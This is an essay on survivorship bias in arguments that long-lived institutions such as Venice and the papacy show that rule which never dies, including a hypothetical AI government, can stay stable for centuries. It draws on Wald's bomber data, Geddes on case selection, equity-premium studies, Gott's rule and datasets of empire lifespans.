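# Survivorship bias in the use of long-lived institutions as precedents for stable rule

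## The argument from old institutions and the cases it leaves out

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. In the study of government, it arises when a writer picks a very old state or office, asks what kept it going, and recommends the answer to everyone else. The Republic of Venice and the papacy are the usual examples. Historians conventionally date the Venetian state from 697 to 1797, when it fell to Napoleon Bonaparte's army. The city survived the republic, and France ceded it to Austria. The papacy, the office of the bishop of Rome as head of the Catholic Church, still exists. For some eleven centuries, with interruptions, popes also governed a large part of central Italy, until the Kingdom of Italy took Rome in 1870. The papacy survived the loss of its state, of which only a small enclave remained. That enclave became Vatican City in 1929.

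Writers have used both to argue that a ruling body which never dies can rule stably for centuries. The same inference is open to anyone thinking about artificial intelligence, since software does not grow old. It bears on persistent AI rule, meaning government by an AI system, or by people acting through one, that its founders intend to continue without a natural end. In steps, the argument runs:

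1. Some ruling bodies outlived all their members by centuries.
2. They did so because the body itself does not die. When a member dies, another takes the seat.
3. An AI ruler would not die either.
4. So an AI ruler could rule stably for centuries.

Steps 3 and 4 are a reconstruction that applies an old argument to a new kind of ruler. The first two steps have long appeared in print.

### Venice and Rome as models

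In the first half of the sixteenth century, Gasparo Contarini, a Venetian senator and later a cardinal, wrote a book about his city's government. Lewes Lewkenor's English translation, *The Commonwealth and Government of Venice*, appeared in 1599 with Contarini's name given as Contareno. Contarini granted that other states had surpassed Venice in empire and in war, but he thought none had matched its institutions and laws, and he took the city's "long continuance" in security and happiness as proof.

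He also came close to step 2. He reasoned that a higher creature governs sheep, not another sheep, so something higher than man ought to govern men. Since the visible world has no such creature, he thought law should govern, and he followed Aristotle in describing law as a mind without appetite. He thought even a perfectly wise and steady man would be a worse choice, because he would soon die, whereas laws "do in a manner concur with eternity". An advocate of AI government would be offering very nearly the same thing, a ruler that has no passions and does not die.

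Contarini knew that other republics had failed. He blamed the ruin of Sparta and Rome on their founders, who had built them for war and left them unfit for peace. But he had never read of a kingship that did not soon decline into tyranny, while many commonwealths had prospered for ages. He therefore treated failure as evidence against monarchy but judged republics by their successes. In a note printed beside this part of the book, apparently by the translator, the writer concedes that Venice may have done well because its territory was small or its site strong, but claims that every other great commonwealth soon perished from having too many commanders. That claim is false as it stands, since Rome's republic lasted for centuries, but the writer was at least considering great commonwealths as a whole group.

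A century later James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), a fictional design for an English republic, called Venice the most equal of all commonwealths in its constitution. He challenged Thomas Hobbes, whom he called Leviathan after Hobbes's book, to name a single sedition there or in Sparta. He blamed the many seditions in Athens and Rome on those cities' particular constitutions, never on popular government as such. He added that no monarch had ever conquered a popular government, and he excluded the Greek cities that fell to Macedon because they "were first broken by themselves". By this reasoning, no failure could count as evidence against popular government.

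Harrington also gave the clearest short statement of step 2. He observed, when explaining how his imaginary republic grew rich, that a lavish son usually follows a frugal father, "whereas a commonwealth is her own heir". The book ends with the lawgiver looking back on fifty fictional years of success.

However, Harrington's reasoning does not fit step 3 well. He expected his commonwealth to last because its officers served short terms, stood down for an equal interval, and made way for others. He warned that prolonging a magistracy destroys the "life or natural motion of a commonwealth". The words "does not die" therefore mean different things in steps 2 and 3. Venice's Great Council outlived its members by replacing them, and each replacement brought in someone with different opinions and different friends. A single AI system that stays in office indefinitely looks more like a king who does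 not age. An AI government could copy the Venetian arrangement, with successive systems and fixed terms, but somebody would then have to control the succession, and the argument includes no account of who that would be.

The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay discussed the papacy's long survival in *Ranke's History Of The Popes*, his October 1840 review of Leopold Ranke's work for the *Edinburgh Review*. He traced the popes back from the one who crowned Napoleon to the one who crowned Pepin in the eighth century, and further still. Venice came next in age, he wrote, but "the republic of Venice is gone, and the Papacy remains". His comparison includes only one government that fell, and it had been among the longest-lived in Europe.

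Macaulay thought the papacy had survived because the Church of Rome knew, as no other church did, how to deal with enthusiasts, the zealots whom other churches either left uncontrolled or drove out. He also described how near the papacy's end had seemed. French armies had carried off the pope, who died their prisoner, and Macaulay thought it no wonder that in 1799 "even sagacious observers" believed the Church's hour had come. Had they been right, nobody would now cite the papacy as a precedent, and its skill with enthusiasts would look like an oddity of a failed institution.

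The sales description of Contarini's *The Republic of Venice*, a modern English edition of the same treatise, still presents Venice as the only city that built a durable republicanism, and as evidence that fallible people can construct a stable government. One case is enough to show that this is possible. But if Venice was the only city to succeed, every other city that tried failed.

The word "could" in step 4 raises much the same problem. If it means only that centuries of AI rule are not impossible, Venice is more than enough support. But people usually cite precedents to show that something is likely, or at least a reasonable bet, and for that they need to know how many comparable bodies were founded and how many lasted. The missing cases matter even more for step 2. The Roman Senate and the councils of Athens and Sparta also replaced their dead members, and a feature that the failures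 shared with the survivors cannot by itself explain survival. At most, step 2 shows that replacing members removes one cause of collapse, the death of an irreplaceable ruler, while the other causes remain.

### Abraham Wald's bombers

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American commanders want to armour their bombers where the returning planes show the most holes, and the statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines, because planes hit there do not come back. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked the story against the surviving documents. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. But Casselman adds in a postscript that W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, later recalled the core of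 the story. Wallis said that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald reasoned that hits on vulnerable parts were missing from the sample.

The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses printed long after the war as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, show how he drew conclusions about the lost planes from the ones that returned. In one invented example, 400 planes go out and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. They carry 202 hits in all, 78 on the fuselage and only 39 on the engines, so anyone looking only at these planes would worry about the fuselage.

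Wald first worked out q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit. He assumed that enemy hits caused all the losses, that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, and that the numbers are large enough for chance variation to drop out. If so, a plane with two hits survives with probability q², one with three hits with probability q³, and so on. Dividing the share of planes that returned with a given number of hits by the matching power of q puts the lost planes back in. The restored shares must then add up to the share of all planes that took any hit, which is 160 out of 400:

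0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.400

The solution is q = 0.85. Next he compared each part's share of the observed hits with its share of the plane's surface. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface but show only 19.3% of the hits, so their chance of surviving a hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61. The fuselage makes up 34.6% of the surface and shows 38.6% of the hits, which gives 0.95. A hit on the engines therefore brings the plane down 39% of the time, compared with 5% for the fuselage, although someone looking only at the holes would think the fuselage was more vulnerable.

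Besides the damage on the returning planes, Wald used the number of planes that had set out and an independent estimate of where shots land. He based the estimate on surface area in this case, but could also have made it by firing dummy bullets. He showed that this estimate was indispensable. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, either no shots hit the rest of the plane or all that do are fatal, and it is impossible to tell which from the returning planes alone. Analysts later used the method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam, according to the Center for Naval Analyses.

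Histories of Venice have the same bias as Wald's sample of returning planes, because they record only the dangers that a surviving state came through. Contarini told with pride how his ancestor, the doge Andrea Contarini, saved the city in the war with Genoa, the most dangerous it had ever fought, when the enemy already thought victory certain. For him the episode showed the virtue of the founders' descendants, but it is also an example of a danger that the state survived. A reader who knows only the chronicle of a surviving state will think wars, debts and plots less deadly than they are. To correct that impression, we would need a count of all the states, including those that fell, and some idea of the dangers they all faced, as Wald had for planes.

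### Terms for counting institutions

Demographers and engineers have terms for this kind of count that also apply to institutions. The examples below use invented figures for 100 imaginary towns that each set up a governing council in 1200.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | The group of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one | For Venice, other self-governing cities; for the papacy, other religious bodies that ruled |
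| Cohort | All the institutions founded or active in a given place and period, followed forward whatever became of them | All 100 councils, including one that collapsed in its first winter |
| Base rate | How often an outcome occurs in a whole group of comparable cases, failures included | 10 of the 100 councils last two centuries, a base rate of 10% |
| Survival function | The share of a cohort still existing at each age | 70% of the councils at age 30, 50% at age 60, 10% at age 200 |
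| Half-life | The time by which half of a cohort has ended | 60 years for the councils |
| Hazard rate | The chance that an institution still existing at a given age ends in the next year | Of the 70 councils that reach age 30, one falls within the year, a hazard of about 1.4% |
| Censored case | An institution whose full lifespan is unknown because it began before the records or still existed when they stop | The papacy, which has not ended |

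The hazard rate is the most useful of these for step 2. A king's hazard of dying rises steeply once he is old. A council that replaces its members avoids that rise, which is the real advantage Contarini and Harrington noticed. But a hazard that does not rise with age can still be high. If institutions face a steady 1% chance of ending each year, half of them will be gone within 69 years.

Censoring affects the famous cases at both ends. Contarini counted 1,100 years for Venice, starting from the refugees who fled into the lagoon from Attila's Huns. Librarians at the University of Pennsylvania, cataloguing Contarini and Lewkenor's *The commonwealth and gouernment of Venice*, date the city's government from 697 to 1797, which also makes 1,100 years but with a different beginning and end. Macaulay wrote that the line of popes runs back until it is "lost in the twilight of fable". Contarini did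 not live to see the end of the state he praised, so he could know only that it had lasted so far.

### What "stable" can mean

The word "stably" in step 4 covers at least three claims: that the institution still exists, that it still rules, and that it still serves its original purpose. The papacy still exists, but it stopped ruling central Italy in 1870, thirty years after Macaulay's essay, so anyone who cites it as a precedent for lasting government has to say whether they mean the office or the state. The Republic of Venice ruled until it ceased to exist in 1797.

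The third claim is the hardest to check, because it requires a view of what the institution was for and because it can be false of an institution that shows no visible break. An institution is captured when a person or faction takes it over and turns it to other ends while its name and offices continue. Harrington admired Venice but conceded that its "greater magistracies are continually wheeled through a few hands", and he found it hard to believe that this caused no inequality. Historians of Venice would have to judge whether this amounted to capture. The problem for the argument does not depend on Venice, because a list of old institutions counts captured ones as survivors. An AI government would likewise still exist and still rule if a small group had quietly rewritten its instructions.

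Even a regime that is stable in all three senses need not be good. How long a government lasts depends on how hard it is to remove, and it may be hard to remove because its subjects are content or because they are helpless. Contarini took Venice's duration as proof of its inhabitants' happiness. Yet Lewkenor's preface puts the number of gentlemen who shared in sovereignty at a little over 3,000, and Harrington called the republic "externally unequal" because it admitted so few of the people it ruled to citizenship. Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for a state of affairs in which some feature of society becomes very likely to persist for a very long time. An oppressive government can be locked in as easily as a just one, and its subjects would have no reason to welcome a ruler who does not age.

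## What a sample of survivors can and cannot show

An institution's long survival needs a special explanation only if luck could not easily have produced it. Before asking why Venice or the papacy lasted, it helps to know how old the oldest institution in a large group would become if all of them were equally likely to fail.

### A thousand years by luck

Suppose that 1,000 institutions start together and that each faces the same hazard rate at every age. If that rate is λ (the Greek letter lambda), the share still existing after t years is

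S(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. A half-life of 100 years corresponds to a λ of about 0.0069, or a 0.7% chance of ending each year. Half the institutions remain after one century and a quarter after two. After ten centuries the share is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1/1,024, so the expected number of thousand-year-old institutions is just under one. If the institutions fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one gets that far is

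1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

and the chance that two or more do is about 26%. On average, the longest-lived of the thousand lasts about 1,080 years, which is very nearly the age that Contarini gave Venice.

The oldest state in this imaginary world never had a better chance of surviving than any other state. Historians might still credit its survival to its founders, its laws or its harbour, and they might be right that all three were excellent.

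None of this shows that Venice was merely lucky, because the result depends heavily on the half-life, and also on how many institutions there were at the start. With a half-life of 50 years, the expected number of thousand-year survivors drops to about 0.001, and finding even one would be good evidence that the institutions were not all alike. With a half-life of 200 years, the expected number is 31, and a thousand-year-old state would be unremarkable.

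A constant hazard is compatible with ordinary historical causes. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) calls this kind of extinction "memoryless", but adds that ecology and the environment can still affect which species die out. Similarly, every state in the imaginary group could fall to an invasion or a bankruptcy that historians can document. "Memoryless" means only that age does not change the odds, so a state that has lasted nine centuries has the same 50% chance of lasting another hundred years as a new one.

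### Finding institutions part-way through their lives

Long-lived institutions are overrepresented among those that exist on any given date, even if the observer isn't looking for them. Suppose a country founds two types of council in equal numbers and at a steady rate, one lasting 10 years and the other 190. The average council lasts 100 years. But on any given date there will be 19 long-lived councils for each short-lived one, because they last 19 times as long. The councils that exist on that date will therefore have an average total lifespan of 181 years. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

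The physicist Carlton Caves (2000) derives the general formula in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. If w(T) is the proportion of all institutions that last T years, their proportion among those existing at a random moment is T × w(T), divided by the mean lifespan. With a constant hazard, the institutions existing at a random moment have a mean lifespan exactly twice that of all institutions. The mean lifespan in the group of 1,000 is 1/λ, or 144 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few institutions last so long. Since the hazard does not depend on age, an institution that exists today will last another 144 years on average. By the same reasoning applied backwards in time, it is already 144 years old on average, so the mean total is 288 years.

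A list of precedents for durable government is more biased than the traveller's list. The traveller writes down whatever exists that day, whereas Contarini and Macaulay chose Venice and the papacy for their age.

### Traits that survivors share

Political scientists call a related mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Barbara Geddes described the logic in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Someone who wants to know why countries A and B grew faster than C to G is looking for something that A and B have and the others lack. A study of A and B alone can find what they have in common, but not whether the others have it too.

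Geddes's main example was a popular claim about economic growth. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control over labour, and many scholars had concluded that controlling labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using American government reports on human rights, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In a sample of seven East Asian countries, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample, which included slow-growing countries, that pattern disappeared, with repression accounting for 7% of the variation and the slope slightly negative. Geddes cautioned that such a simple test could not disprove the claim, since other factors might be hiding a real effect.

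Choosing cases by region was enough to bias the East Asian result, even without choosing them by growth rate, because the region had grown unusually fast. A historian who studies the states with the best archives, or those that people still write about, may likewise be selecting for survival without meaning to.

Geddes also tested part of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which drew mainly on France, Russia and China. Skocpol held that foreign pressure, especially defeat or the threat of invasion, had helped to bring on virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes searched Latin American countries with the social structure that the theory requires for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that had cost the country territory or brought an invasion. Only Bolivia had both, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952. Seven other defeats led to no revolution, while Mexico in 1910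 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes acknowledged that these countries were not a random sample either, but unlike Skocpol's three main cases, which all had revolutions, they included countries that came under severe threat and did not have one.

A study's end date can bias its conclusions in the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that competing groups in Chile would eventually learn that inflation was futile, but his figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. Contarini's praise of Venice has the same weakness, because he wrote it while the republic still stood.

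*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, discusses why the problem should also concern researchers who want to explain only one case, such as Venice. One reason is that "Venice lasted because of its Great Council" implies that a similar city without such a council would probably have fallen sooner, and the history of Venice alone cannot confirm that.

A likelihood ratio shows how much a shared trait is worth. It is the proportion of survivors that have the trait divided by the proportion of failures that have it. Multiplying the odds of survival for the whole group by this ratio gives the odds for an institution with the trait. In the group of 1,000 with a half-life of 100 years, 125 institutions reach age 300 and 875 do not, so the odds are 1 to 7. Now suppose, changing the example so that traits can make a difference, that all 125 survivors replace their dead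 members, as Venice's Great Council did. The trait's value depends entirely on the failures:

| Failures that also replaced dead members | Likelihood ratio | Chance of reaching 300, given the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 875 of 875 | 1 | 125/1,000, or 12.5% |
| 700 of 875 | 1.25 | 125/825, or 15.2% |
| 175 of 875 | 5 | 125/300, or 41.7% |

A history of the 125 survivors would be the same in every row. If all the failures had the trait, the trait does not help explain which institutions survived. If 700 of the failures had it, the 175 institutions without it all failed, so replacing members may well have been necessary for a long life while making one only slightly more likely. Even a ratio of 5 would not prove that the trait caused survival, because rich cities, for example, might have been more likely both to set up councils and to last.

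### Surviving stock markets

Economists have tried to measure how much survivorship bias distorts the record of stock markets. Over the past century, American shares returned about six percentage points a year more than safe short-term investments. This margin, the equity premium, is larger than standard economic models predict, a discrepancy known as the equity premium puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that most of the evidence comes from the United States, whose market survived.

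*Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) models how this kind of selection affects the data. As Goetzmann explains in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (2000), each market in the model follows a random walk with a steady drift and a floor. A market that touches the floor closes and drops out of the sample. The surviving markets show a higher average return than investors could have expected at the start, and the bias grows as the floor rises.

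The model also predicts how survivors' histories will look, and here the parallel with states is close. Brown and colleagues found that a surviving market's average return is higher near the beginning of the record than near the end, because a market that starts close to the floor needs early good luck to get away from it. By the same reasoning, the founding period of a surviving state tends to look unusually successful, even if its founders were no abler than those of states that soon collapsed. Contarini gave the founders of Venice great credit, but he had no way to tell whether their success came from ability or luck.

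Survivors also seem to recover naturally from crises, because those that did not recover are missing from the sample. Goetzmann gives the example of the plunge in London share prices in the early 1970s. Buying at the bottom turned out to be a good bet, but he writes of whether recovery was ever certain, "We will never know." Macaulay's readers were in much the same position when they looked back at the papacy's near-collapse in 1799.

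The size of the bias has been harder to settle. In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share prices for 39 markets from 1921 to 1996. American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, excluding dividends, compared with a median of 0.8% in the other countries. But the median gives a tiny market as much weight as a large one. When Goetzmann weighted the markets outside the United States by the size of their economies, the figure was 3.39%, and he concluded that the difference was too small to explain the puzzle.

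Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, went further and argued that the bias in the American data was probably not significant. They showed that a large bias requires a high initial chance that the market will fail, and they thought a chance that high was unrealistic. The newest estimate falls between these positions. Van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?*, attribute about a third of the American equity premium to survivorship bias. An earlier version, a working paper with the same title by van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020), used data from 55 countries and attributed two of the premium's six percentage points to the bias. They model an investor who estimates the risk of a crash in one country partly from that country's record and partly from other countries' records, and who relies more on the country's own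 record as it grows longer.

Li and Xu's objection is a good one for stock markets, but it depends on the failure rate. If most ruling bodies end within a few centuries, the bias in a sample of thousand-year-old ones will be far larger than any bias in the American share data.

### How far to discount a survivor

A long-lived state proves that long rule is possible, and one that lacked some trait shows that the trait was not necessary for long rule. In some circumstances, a survivor's record should also be taken at face value.

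*Inference About Survivors* (Stambaugh 2011) shows when a survivor's record overstates its expected return. In one simulation, two investments run for ten years and only the one with the higher return survives. Suppose the survivor averaged 5% a year. If both investments had the same expected return, the best estimate of that return is only about 2.3%, because the survivor was probably lucky. If their expected returns were unrelated, the best estimate for the survivor is 5%, and the failed investment makes no difference. Stambaugh concludes that the usual corrections for survivorship bias are generally too severe, because they treat all investments as if they had the same expected return.

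For institutions, the corresponding question is whether Venice had roughly the same chance of lasting as the republics that fell. If institutions differ in robustness, great age is evidence of being one of the robust ones. A mixed group shows why. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 institutions are fragile, with a half-life of 50 years, and 100 are robust, with a half-life of 400. Each keeps the same hazard for as long as it lasts, which I will call a for the fragile ones (1.39% a year) and b for the robust ones (0.17%). If w(t) is the fragile share of those still existing at age t, the average hazard among them is

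h(t) = w(t) × a + (1 − w(t)) × b

The fragile institutions fail faster, so w(t) falls with age, and h(t) falls with it.

| Age | Fragile left | Robust left | Fragile share | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 1.26% |
| 100 | 225 | 84 | 73% | 1.06% |
| 200 | 56 | 71 | 44% | 0.71% |
| 400 | 4 | 50 | 7% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 18 | 0% | 0.17% |

No institution in this group has become stronger. As the philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." An institution might also grow more robust by learning from its crises, but a falling average hazard cannot by itself show that this happened. Ord finds that the average can fall even when every member of the group is becoming more likely to fail each year, provided their hazards do not rise too steeply. So an old institution could be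 in decline and still be more likely to last than a young one.

The more the members of a group differ, the more very old ones it will contain. In *The relative tail of longevity and the mean remaining lifetime*, the demographers Finkelstein and Vaupel cite simulations of lifespans in which greater differences between individuals lengthened the tail of long lives. Such differences may explain why very old companies are more common than they would be if all companies faced the same constant risk of failure.

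We cannot tell from a single old institution whether it came from a mixed group or from a uniform one in which it happened to last longest, but we can tell from a full count of the group. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* gives a simple test, which is to plot the number of survivors against age. If the points form a straight line when only the number of survivors is on a logarithmic scale, the hazard is constant. If they form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, survival follows a power law, and the chance of surviving the next year improves with age. The test needs good data on early failures, but some very short-lived states may have left no trace.

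### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

Some writers have tried to predict how long a thing will last from its age alone. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott, whose account Caves quotes, reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence. In that case, it had between two years and eight months left, if three quarters of its life had passed, and 24 years left, if only a quarter had. The Wall came down twenty years later.

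In general form, Gott's rule gives the chance that something of age t will last at least a further x years as

P = t/(t + x)

A thing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance of lasting for a further period between 1/39 and 39 times its present age.

The Lindy effect is a looser version of the idea. It broadly holds that, for many kinds of thing, those that have lasted longer can be expected to last longer still. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers, set in Lindy's Deli, and the writer Nassim Taleb popularised it. Ord points out that the narrow forms conflict. If the average remaining life always equals the present age, the chance of survival must fall with the inverse square of age. If the median remaining life equals the present age, which is Gott's rule, the chance falls only in inverse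 proportion to age, so tripling the age cuts it to a third. More generally, *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adapts a proof by Eliazar to show that lifespans must follow a power law whenever expected remaining life is proportional to age.

Caves, Gott's most persistent critic, accepts that Gott's reasoning holds for something whose age is unknown, but in that case it predicts nothing. Once the age is known, he argues, the only correct step is to start from one's prior beliefs about such lifespans and rule out those shorter than the present age. That gives Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T², which amounts to assuming that the hazard at age T is 1/T. This assumption is reasonable only for someone who knows of no time scale that matters to the thing in question. But human institutions do have such a time scale, since loyalties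 and management change over about 30 years, or at most a lifetime.

In 1999, to test Gott's rule, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and chose the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so. Gott declined, arguing in part that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. Caves (2008) later reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs died before reaching twice their 1999 age. The bets were unfair to the rule in one respect, because Caves had deliberately picked the oldest dogs, but anyone who applies the rule to the papacy because it is so old is making the same kind of selection.

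Gott's own tests mostly succeeded, but they are weak evidence for his rule because its ranges are so wide. According to Ord, Gott applied the rule to 44 plays running in New York on the day his paper came out in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% range. About 94% of 313 world leaders also left power within their predicted ranges. The range for the journal *Nature*, for example, which was then 123 years old, ran from about three more years to 4,800. Caves found it more revealing that the rule gives such high probabilities to very long futures. It gave *Nature* a 1 in 20 chance of lasting more than another 2,337 years.

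Ord is more sympathetic, and thinks that present age is a good starting estimate of remaining life for someone with little other information, but a poor substitute for a real survival curve. If people guessed every year of their lives that they would live as long again as they already had, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, but most would be badly wrong.

He also shows that the effect lasts indefinitely only if some members of the group might have a hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If every institution faces at least some minimum risk, additional age eventually stops being evidence of lower risk. In the mixed group above, the average hazard falls by four fifths in the first 400 years and can never drop below 0.17%.

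### From an old institution to a new one

Step 4 of the argument from old institutions infers the prospects of a new ruler from the age of Venice or the papacy. Neither unequal robustness nor Gott's rule supports that inference. In the mixed group, an institution that has lasted 400 years has a 47% chance of lasting another 400. A new institution from the same group has a 5% chance of reaching 400. The old institution's age shows that it is probably robust, but the new one has a 90% chance of being fragile, however long another member of the group has lasted.

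Under Gott's rule, a thousand-year-old institution has an even chance of lasting another thousand years, while a one-year-old institution has a 1 in 1,001 chance. The formula uses only the institution's own age, so the longevity of other institutions does not affect the estimate.

To argue that the new government will copy whatever made the old one robust, an advocate has to know what that was, and finding out requires the comparison with failures that Geddes described. The advocate also has to decide how similar the two governments are. If the new government is enough like Venice for Venice's survival to count in its favour, then failed republics that resemble the new government just as closely must count against it. The advocate can avoid this only by naming something that Venice and the new government share and the failed republics lacked.

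## How long states and empires have lasted

Over the past fifteen years, several researchers have tried to count all empires and other large states, including those that fell early. Some find that the average hazard stays the same at every age, and others find that it rises for about two centuries and then levels off. If states differed widely in robustness and never weakened, the average hazard would fall with age, as it did in the mixed group above, but none of the larger counts shows this.

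### Empires that ended at any age

Samuel Arbesman published an early count, *The Life-Spans of Empires*, in 2011. He took 41 empires from tables that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s, covering the years from 3000 BC to AD 600. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, which reprints the list, the mean lifespan was 220 years and the lifespans roughly followed an exponential curve, as they would if an empire's risk of ending did not change with age. Twenty-one empires lasted 130 years or less. Only Parthia (seven centuries) and Elam, in what is now Iran (ten centuries), lasted more than five centuries. Arbesman conceded that more complicated equations could describe the data more precisely, but the exponential has the advantage of needing only one parameter. With so few cases, the analysis could easily have missed a modest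 effect of age.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years, using a database that economists had built to study trade. The empires' lifespans had a mean of 298 years, a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. An exponential curve with the same mean has a median of 207 and a standard deviation of 298. If empires wore out with age, their lifespans would cluster more closely, and the standard deviation would tend to be smaller than the mean. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical curves, gave a p-value of 0.71, far above the 0.05 below which statisticians usually reject a fit. Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the lifespans are exponential. The test was also rather lenient, because he had estimated the curve's only parameter from the same data, but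 a fit this close would probably pass a stricter version.

A mean lifespan of 298 years corresponds to about a 0.34% chance of ending each year. At that rate, about six of the 168 empires should last more than 1,000 years by chance. The five longest-lived all did: the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, Elam, the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice. Venice's age therefore needs no special explanation when compared with this group. The Pandyans and Elam, at around 2,000 years each, are more surprising, because the same rate gives only about a 2% chance of two such cases. Either they were unusually robust or the compilers counted several successive states as one.

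Ciliberti also traced each empire's size over its life by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their initial size and stayed there until they fell. Longer-lived ones shrank noticeably towards the end. But on average, empires were still about as large when they collapsed as they had been over their whole history, so their size would have given contemporaries little warning.

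Other researchers have reached conflicting results from similar material. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, used a list of 87 civilisations compiled by Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, and found a constant risk of 0.35% a year, almost exactly Ciliberti's figure. Yet Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, which covers civilisations of the same period, 3000 BC to AD 1000, reports a risk that rises with age. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that their lifespans followed a power law, which would mean that the risk falls with age, though 22 cases are very few for distinguishing between curves.

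### The case for ageing

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of whether states become more vulnerable with age, concluded that the risk of termination rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's formation and then stabilised. Kemp, a co-author, describes the data in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team used 324 states dating from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from MOROS ("mortality of states"), a dataset it built, and 291 from Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies.

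In their Saturating Risk model, the hazard starts low, rises, and levels off after about 200 years. The evidence for the model is that few states ended early. The most common lifespan in both datasets was around 200 years. If the hazard were constant, more states would end in their first few decades than in any later period of the same length, because more of them would still exist at the start.

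The team compared Saturating Risk with other possible survival curves using the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. The score is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter is worth having only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Saturating Risk had the lowest score.

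A state's risk of ending rises at first and then levels off, which allows a few states to last far longer than the rest. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's announcement of the study, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. The title of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is misleading, because a 200-year-old state is in no more danger than a 600-year-old one. Both are in more danger than a new state, which contradicts the common intuition that long survival makes a government safer.

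The ageing pattern remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived than other states. They also used both early and late estimates for disputed dates, and found similar patterns in Europe, the Americas and China. The two datasets overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists Seshat among the dataset's main sources, along with Taagepera's surveys, from which Arbesman had drawn the opposite conclusion.

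Kemp also cites evidence that does not depend on lists of states. A complex system often recovers more slowly from disturbances when it is close to an abrupt change. The populations of Neolithic Europe's first farmers and of the Pueblo societies in the American Southwest recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. This is good evidence that societies can lose resilience, but much weaker evidence that states do so over their first two centuries. However, the Pueblo cycles of growth and collapse did take about that long on average.

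In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse, Kemp argues that early states grew up wherever rulers could seize and store resources, monopolise weapons and stop people from leaving. The resulting hierarchies, in words Wismayer quotes in *Humanity's Endgame*, "contain the seeds of their own demise". Kemp and his colleagues suggest growing inequality, environmental damage and conflict within the elite as possible causes of ageing. The survival curves cannot distinguish between these causes because they are based only on dates. The plateau also does not prove that individual states stop ageing. Ord's point about averages applies here too, since the early loss of fragile states can hide a rising risk in the rest.

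The most recent attempt at a general law assumes decline from the outset. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, describe an empire's territory, x, with the equation

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

Here t is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before it), r sets the pace of expansion, and α is the growth rate of the administrative burden. They fitted the curve to 14 empires. For Britain, the best-fitting value of α was about 7% a year. They point out that the Colonial Service grew almost as fast, from roughly 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

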